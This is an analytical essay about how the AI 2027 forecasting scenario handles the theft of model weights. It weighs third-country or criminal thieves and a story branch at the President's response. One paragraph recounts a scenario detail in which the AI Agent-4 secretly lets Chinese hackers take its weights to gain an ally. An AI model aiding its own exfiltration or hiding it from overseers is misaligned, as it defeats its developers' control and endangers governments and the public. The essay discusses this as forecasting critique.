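Most critics have objected to the theft scene without rewriting it. One reader of the Chinese coverage wanted Chinese companies to compete with good models of their own, and Jessica wanted the authors to mark the points where someone could have chosen differently. A scenario could adopt either suggestion and still include theft.

A writer could make a third country the thief, either instead of China or in addition to it. Russian intelligence already tries to steal Agent-2 in *AI 2027* and fails. If it had succeeded, American and Chinese leaders would both have learned that leads are hard to keep, without learning anything bad about each other. In the payoff example, theft by a third party raises *t* without lowering *p*, so the government that started with 90 percent confidence in its rival would hold back even without inspectors. However, a third country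 with a stolen model may have to join any treaty, and three governments are less likely to agree than two.

If the thieves were criminals or terrorists, the problem would be more plainly shared. Fearon thinks the main security threat from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within. Bessent's list of topics includes a similar fear. China has proposed export controls on its own AI tools that can hack, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A scene in which a gang steals one of those tools from a Chinese company would be believable, and the Chinese officials in it would have the same worries as the American officials in *AI 2027*.

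The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario came close to presenting the theft as a problem the two countries share. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights because it wants an ally, so both governments are victims of the same AI. American officials never find this out, and they respond as if China alone had wronged them. If they did find out, they would have to decide whether to warn Beijing. A warning might prevent a catastrophe, but Chinese leaders could take it for a trick to make them give up a valuable model, much as they suspect a ruse at the summit in the slowdown ending.

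If the authors think China is the most likely thief, replacing it with Russia or a criminal gang to improve the effect on readers would make the scenario a less honest forecast. They could instead keep the Chinese theft and let the story branch at the President's response. In one branch he sabotages DeepCent, as he does in the existing scenario. In the other he secures OpenBrain's next model and tells Beijing that neither country can count on keeping a lead, so he is willing to discuss limits, with inspectors on both sides. China might refuse, or accept and cheat, and the authors would have to work out which was more likely.
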